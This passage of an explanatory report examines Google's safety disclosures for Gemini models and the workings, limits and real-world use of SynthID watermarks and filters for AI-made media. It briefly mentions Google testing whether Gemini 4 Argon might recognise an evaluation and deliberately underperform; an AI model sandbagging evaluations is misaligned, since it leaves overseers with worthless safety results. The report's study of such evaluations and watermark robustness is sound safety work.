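The promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came later that year. By July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, could compare what seven developers had published about tests for biological and chemical dangers. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's disclosure for 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, with numerical results and comparisons with other models and people, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published nothing of the kind for its R1 model. Google was therefore slow to publish and less thorough than the best developers, but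 much more thorough than the worst.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google did better with its next two generations. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published both a model card and a separate report under the Frontier Safety Framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the card had more information than earlier ones on training data, distribution and intended uses. In the framework report, Google DeepMind explained how it had looked for ways the model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It admitted that its estimates of that harm were highly uncertain because historical data was so scarce.

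Google again used a staged release for Gemini 4 Argon. A small group of cybersecurity partners got the model on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got it on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, set out the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

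Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also dates from that month and runs to more than 90 pages. It has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a reassuring result worthless. In 2023, Google published no dangerous-capability results for Ultra at launch.

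A long report takes time to examine, however, and Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, four weeks after Argon's wide release. A long report is also not necessarily independent. Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations, but readers have to trust Google to have included everything that matters. These documents are evidence of how the company's practice has changed, but no public record credits Collins with the improvement.

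### What would settle the question

For benchmarks, Google could publish the exact prompts, the number of attempts per question, the scoring code and the model's answers. It could also give a few independent researchers access before the announcement, so they could rerun the tests and publish whatever they found. Google could still advertise its best score, as long as it showed the rival's score by the same method next to it.

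Outsiders need less information to check a demonstration. Google could have prevented most of the argument over the "Hands-on" video by publishing an unedited recording, the full prompts, the name of the model and the number of failed attempts.

Safety claims are harder to check, because a complete account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Google could still publish in advance what result would stop a release, then publish the scores on the day the model comes out, along with who tested it, for how long and with what access. An outside body would have to see everything, including the dangerous details, and give its own verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access to Gemini 3, is an obvious candidate, provided it can publish an unfavourable verdict without Google's approval.

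## Limited access and watermarks for AI-made images and video

Google can't control what happens to a clip after someone posts it, however well it tests the video generator before release. A fake video can reach millions of people who have never used the tool that made it, so some safeguards have to work for viewers.

Collins argues only briefly for these safeguards. In the two posts on media tools that he signed alone, he wrote that Google had worked closely with artists and would watermark the results. In *Empowering YouTube creators with generative AI*, Collins (2024) promised that clips would carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's imperceptible watermark, and that YouTube would label them as AI-made. In May 2025 he wrote that SynthID helps people identify AI-made content and can "reduce the chances of misinformation and misattribution".

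The rest of the case, safety tests and filters, comes from the May 2024 announcement of Veo and Imagen 3, which has no byline. Google wrote that it had been "conducting safety tests, applying filters, setting guardrails", but it gave no results. A filter blocks a harmful request or result, whereas a watermark only helps people find out where a hateful video came from after someone has made it.

### How access widened

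In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it produced historically absurd pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. That gave Google a reason to be careful with Imagen 3, which it announced three months later. Google didn't mention the pause in that announcement, so any link is a guess.

Imagen 3 had a waitlist like Veo's. Google let selected creators try Imagen 3 in an experimental tool called ImageFX and Veo in another called VideoFX, which started in the United States (Iljic and Yim, 2024, *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*). Google said that working with film-makers helped it improve how it designed and released the technology. It does not seem to have published how many people it let in, what faults they found or what it changed as a result.

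Collins's September 2024 post was about a much larger audience, "millions of creators and billions of users". Google would build Veo and Imagen 3 into Dream Screen, a feature of YouTube's short-video service, Shorts. A creator would type a prompt and pick one of four Imagen 3 pictures, which Veo would turn into a six-second background. Standalone six-second clips would follow in 2025. It is harder to fake a news event with a six-second background than with a full video generator, so the format somewhat limited misuse, though Collins didn't present it as a safety measure. In December, van den Oord and Roman (2024) reported in *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* that YouTube creators and business customers were using Veo.

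Veo 3 had no public waitlist. Collins announced it on 20 May 2025, and US subscribers to Google's top plan, Ultra, could use it that day. It was the first Veo model to generate sound, including speech, which makes fake street interviews and news reports much easier to produce. Ten days later, Google was selling the Ultra plan in 73 countries and giving subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan limited access to Veo 3, according to Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025).

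This is hard to reconcile with the argument that a more capable model needs more checking before most people get it. Google may well have done that checking privately, but a subscription, unlike a waitlist, admits anyone who pays. Google went further in May 2026 with Gemini Omni, a newer model that makes video from text, images, sound or other video. It began releasing a version, Omni Flash, to all its paying AI subscribers worldwide at once, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

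By then Google was relying much less on limited access, and so more on its filters and watermarks.

### How SynthID marks images and video

SynthID uses two trained neural networks, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explained in *SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The first, the encoder, marks a finished picture by changing its pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. The second, the decoder, estimates whether a picture contains the mark, without needing the original. The mark also carries a small amount of data, which can help to show where the picture came from. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark images from any generator, including another company's.

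Google watermarks video the same way, through its pixels, and watermarks sound through its frequencies. It also attaches Content Credentials, a record of how a file was made and edited, in a format from the industry group C2PA. This record can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is stored in the file's metadata, and people often remove it by accident.

Watermark designers have to compromise between how invisible a mark is and how well it survives changes, because they could easily make a visible mark that survives almost anything. Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on human judges to check that the marks were invisible, and tested whether they survived everyday changes such as compression.

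The best published figures are for SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google supplies to partners. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, it caught 99.72% of marked images across worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images.

Suppose people check a million images and 100,000 of them carry the mark. At those rates, the detector would miss 280 of the marked images and wrongly flag 900 of the unmarked ones. The next best method would miss about 16,600. These results are excellent if they hold outside the laboratory, but Google's own researchers produced them. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents for Google's public detector.

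Deliberate attacks are a separate problem from everyday editing. Gowal and colleagues wrote that perfect security is impossible and that they had therefore tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

### How it marks text

To watermark text, which has no pixels to adjust, SynthID slightly changes how a language model picks its next token. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method.

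Suppose a model has written "The soup was" and considers "hot" and "warm" equally likely to come next. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to give each word a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. SynthID then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. If "hot" scores 1 and "warm" scores 0, SynthID picks "warm" only when both draws are "warm", which happens 25% of the time, so "hot" appears 75% of the time instead of 50%. In other contexts "warm" will score higher, so on average the two words stay equally common.

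The detector recalculates the scores with the key and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. If every word were an even choice like this one, marked text would average 0.625. A 16-word passage is too short to judge reliably, because unmarked text of that length would reach 0.625 by luck about 23% of the time. For 400 words, the chance is less than one in a million.

The real system runs a longer knockout tournament. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, and each round has its own scores. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives more evidence per word. But when the model is almost certain of the next word, nearly every candidate is the same word, so there is hardly anything to mark. Short factual answers are therefore especially hard to identify.

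To test whether the watermark made answers worse, the researchers sent some Gemini users' questions to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. In a smaller test, human raters compared answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. In another test, the watermark slowed a model by 0.57%.

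Google has good evidence that watermarking text takes little computing power and doesn't annoy users. The 20 million responses don't show that the detector works, though, because the researchers tested it on much smaller open models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, SynthID caught more marked text of the same length than Gumbel sampling, the best comparable method.

The researchers acknowledged that editing or paraphrasing text weakens the watermark, and that the method only covers text from developers who choose to apply it. They also acknowledged that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which anyone can run on their own computer. The same problem applies to open models that generate images and video.

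### What people made with Veo 3

Within weeks of Veo 3's release, people were posting racist and antisemitic videos that seemed to come from it. The watchdog group Media Matters collected examples from TikTok in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, published in July 2025. Some portrayed Black people as monkeys or criminals. One, in which a police officer shoots at a Black person, had 14.2 million views. Media Matters identified the videos from clues such as a "Veo" label in the corner, captions, and a running time of eight seconds or less, so a few may have come from other tools.

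If most of the videos did come from Veo, Google's filters failed to stop them. A watermark would have made little difference because, as Media Matters pointed out, a hateful message doesn't have to look real to do harm. Many viewers clearly knew the videos were made with AI and enjoyed them anyway.

YouTube had a similar problem. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* described a channel with 27 videos and more than 175,000 views. The clips had Veo's visible mark in the corner. YouTube removed the channel only after 404 Media asked about it. This case is worse for Google than the TikTok videos because Google owns the generator, the watermark and YouTube. Collins seems to have said nothing in public about either case.

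SynthID was much more useful with false news. In July 2025, after Israel bombed Damascus, TikTok users posted fake footage of the strikes. Journalists at the European Broadcasting Union ran clips through Google's detector and described five of them in EBU Spotlight's *Wave of AI videos falsely depict Israeli airstrikes in Syria* (2025). The detector identified four as Google's, including one with almost 135,000 views. It didn't flag the fifth, so the journalists had to compare the building in it with satellite images and real news footage to show it was fake. That clip may have come from another company's tool, or its mark may have been too weak to detect.

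Google's filters did badly in a later test of its image generator Nano Banana Pro. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked for pictures to illustrate 30 false stories that had spread in October and November 2025. The generator made all 30 on the first attempt, including one of people tampering with a ballot box in Arizona, and sometimes added convincing, unrequested details. Since the filters refused none of the requests, they evidently aren't aimed at false news. However, a test of 30 hand-picked prompts can't show how often ordinary users make such pictures, and some of the same pictures could serve as satire or teaching material.

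### Visible marks

Ten days after launching Veo 3, Google added a visible watermark to Veo 3 videos. It exempted those made in Flow, its tool for film-makers, by Ultra members, who had the fullest access to the model.

A visible mark is weak evidence that a video is AI-made. In June 2025 the fact-checking group Annie Lab (2025) investigated a viral clip with a Veo logo and noted that anyone can add such a logo to a genuine video. Google's image search confirmed that the clip was AI-made by labelling it "Made with Google AI". One of the false Damascus videos also had a Veo logo, but it was tiny.

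Even so, the visible watermark is the only one people can see without checking for it, and in August 2026 Google made it optional. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, said the company was balancing "creative control and safety", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. Users can turn it off for images, music and Omni's videos, except in countries that legally require a visible mark. SynthID and the Content Credentials stay in the file, so a suspicious viewer can still look for them, though most people scrolling through videos on a phone won't.

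### Who can check a file

Collins announced SynthID Detector in the same post as Veo 3. The website checks whether all or part of an uploaded file carries the watermark. He described it as a way "to help people identify AI-generated content", but at first only early testers could use it. Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026, more than sixteen months after Collins's post, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). By comparison, Veo 3 had expanded from one country to 73 in ten days.

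Google offered other ways to check in the meantime. It added image checks to the Gemini app in November 2025 and video checks the next month, then extended them to Search and Chrome in 2026. There may also have been a good reason to hold the detector back, since Gowal and colleagues list limiting its use as a possible defence against attack. But if Google thought giving everyone a detector was too risky, that was also a reason to release the generator more slowly.

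Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the detector now recognises marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as well as Google, with Apple to follow. A positive result means that AI probably made or edited the file, which might still be a real photograph with a small retouch. A negative result is much less informative because, as Rijo explained, the file may have come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark.

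Google usually describes SynthID's success by how much content it has marked. In May 2025, Collins put the total at 10 billion images, videos, audio files and texts. A year later, Tarre (2026) reported more than 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. The latest figure is 180 billion items, from gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

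Rijo reported that people make about a million checks a day. If the last two totals count the same kinds of thing, Google and its partners marked nearly 570 million items a day between May and October 2026, or about 570 for every check. Checks by individuals can therefore cover only a tiny part of what people generate. That isn't necessarily a failure, because most AI-made pictures never deceive anyone and one check by a journalist can warn a large audience.

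Gowal and colleagues expect most checks to be automatic, with detectors running on most content people share online. If a platform found the watermark and labelled the video itself, viewers would learn that it was AI-made without having to suspect it first. In July 2025, the EBU's journalists found that labels on TikTok often depended on whether the person posting the video chose to add one.

### Measurements that would settle the question

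To test Collins's claim that watermarks reduce misinformation, researchers could run the detector on a large sample of misleading AI-made images and videos already collected by fact-checkers, whichever tools made them. SynthID would be a major safeguard if the detector flagged 70% of the sample, but a minor one if it flagged 10% because most fakes came from tools without the watermark, however well the mark survived editing. The detector flagged four of the five Damascus clips, but five clips picked by journalists are far too few to generalise from.

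An independent laboratory could measure the error rates by posting marked and unmarked files on the big platforms, downloading them and checking the copies. The public detector's terms ban bulk checking by software, so Google would have to give the laboratory special access.

To check the filters, someone could repeat NewsGuard's test on every new model, using fresh false stories of the same kind. They should add a matching set of harmless requests, so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

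YouTube is in the best position to find out whether labels work. For some AI-made videos, it could show a label to a random half of viewers, then compare how many people in each group believed or shared what they saw. It could also publish how many uploaded videos carry a SynthID mark, what share of them it labels, and how long the ones that break its rules stay up.
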